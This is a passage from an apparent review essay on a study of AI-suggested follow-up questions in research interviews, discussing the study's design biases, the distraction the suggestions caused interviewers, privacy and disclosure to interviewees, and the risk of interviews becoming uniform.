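The interviewers asked about as many questions of their own as before and added roughly three from the AI. This is encouraging, but the design favored the AI. The interview without it always came first, so practice may explain part of the gain. A research assistant played the interviewee and was told not to give exhaustive answers unless the interviewer probed, which guaranteed that extra follow-ups would find something. The interviewers rated the quality themselves. In the paper's positionality statement, the lead researcher describes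 human-AI interviewing as inevitable. This disclosure is useful to readers, and companies that publish interview studies could easily include a similar statement.

Afterward, the interviewers said they welcomed the AI as a tool that caught things they had missed, but they didn't want it to judge them, compete with them or speak to the interviewee. One said she would ignore a suggestion to keep probing if the person looked upset. Cotter and colleagues want a human to make that sort of judgment, and in this setup the interviewer still could.

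However, the assistance took up some of the attention that makes a human interviewer valuable. Good suggestions were more distracting than bad ones, because interviewers had to weigh them against their own ideas. One interviewer described "creative shadowing", in which the AI's idea displaced the question she had been forming. The keywords took an average of 3.3 seconds to appear, which is an awkward silence when the other person doesn't know the reason for it. Another interviewer found herself watching for the end of an answer so that she could click the button.

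Interviewers in earlier research disagreed about whether to tell interviewees that an AI is helping, because knowing might change what people say. Liu and colleagues' system sent the conversation to OpenAI as it happened, so they avoided some of the privacy risk by using a role-player instead of a real interviewee. Researchers using the system with real participants would have a strong reason to tell them.

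An AI-assisted interviewer still talks to one person at a time, so this approach can't replace a study of 80,508 people. It looks more useful for projects with dozens of newly trained research assistants, who may forget to probe. But one of the interviewers worried that relying on AI would make everyone's interviews alike. There is some support for this worry, because about a third of the follow-up questions in the assisted interviews came from the AI, and a large team using the same model would share some of its biases.
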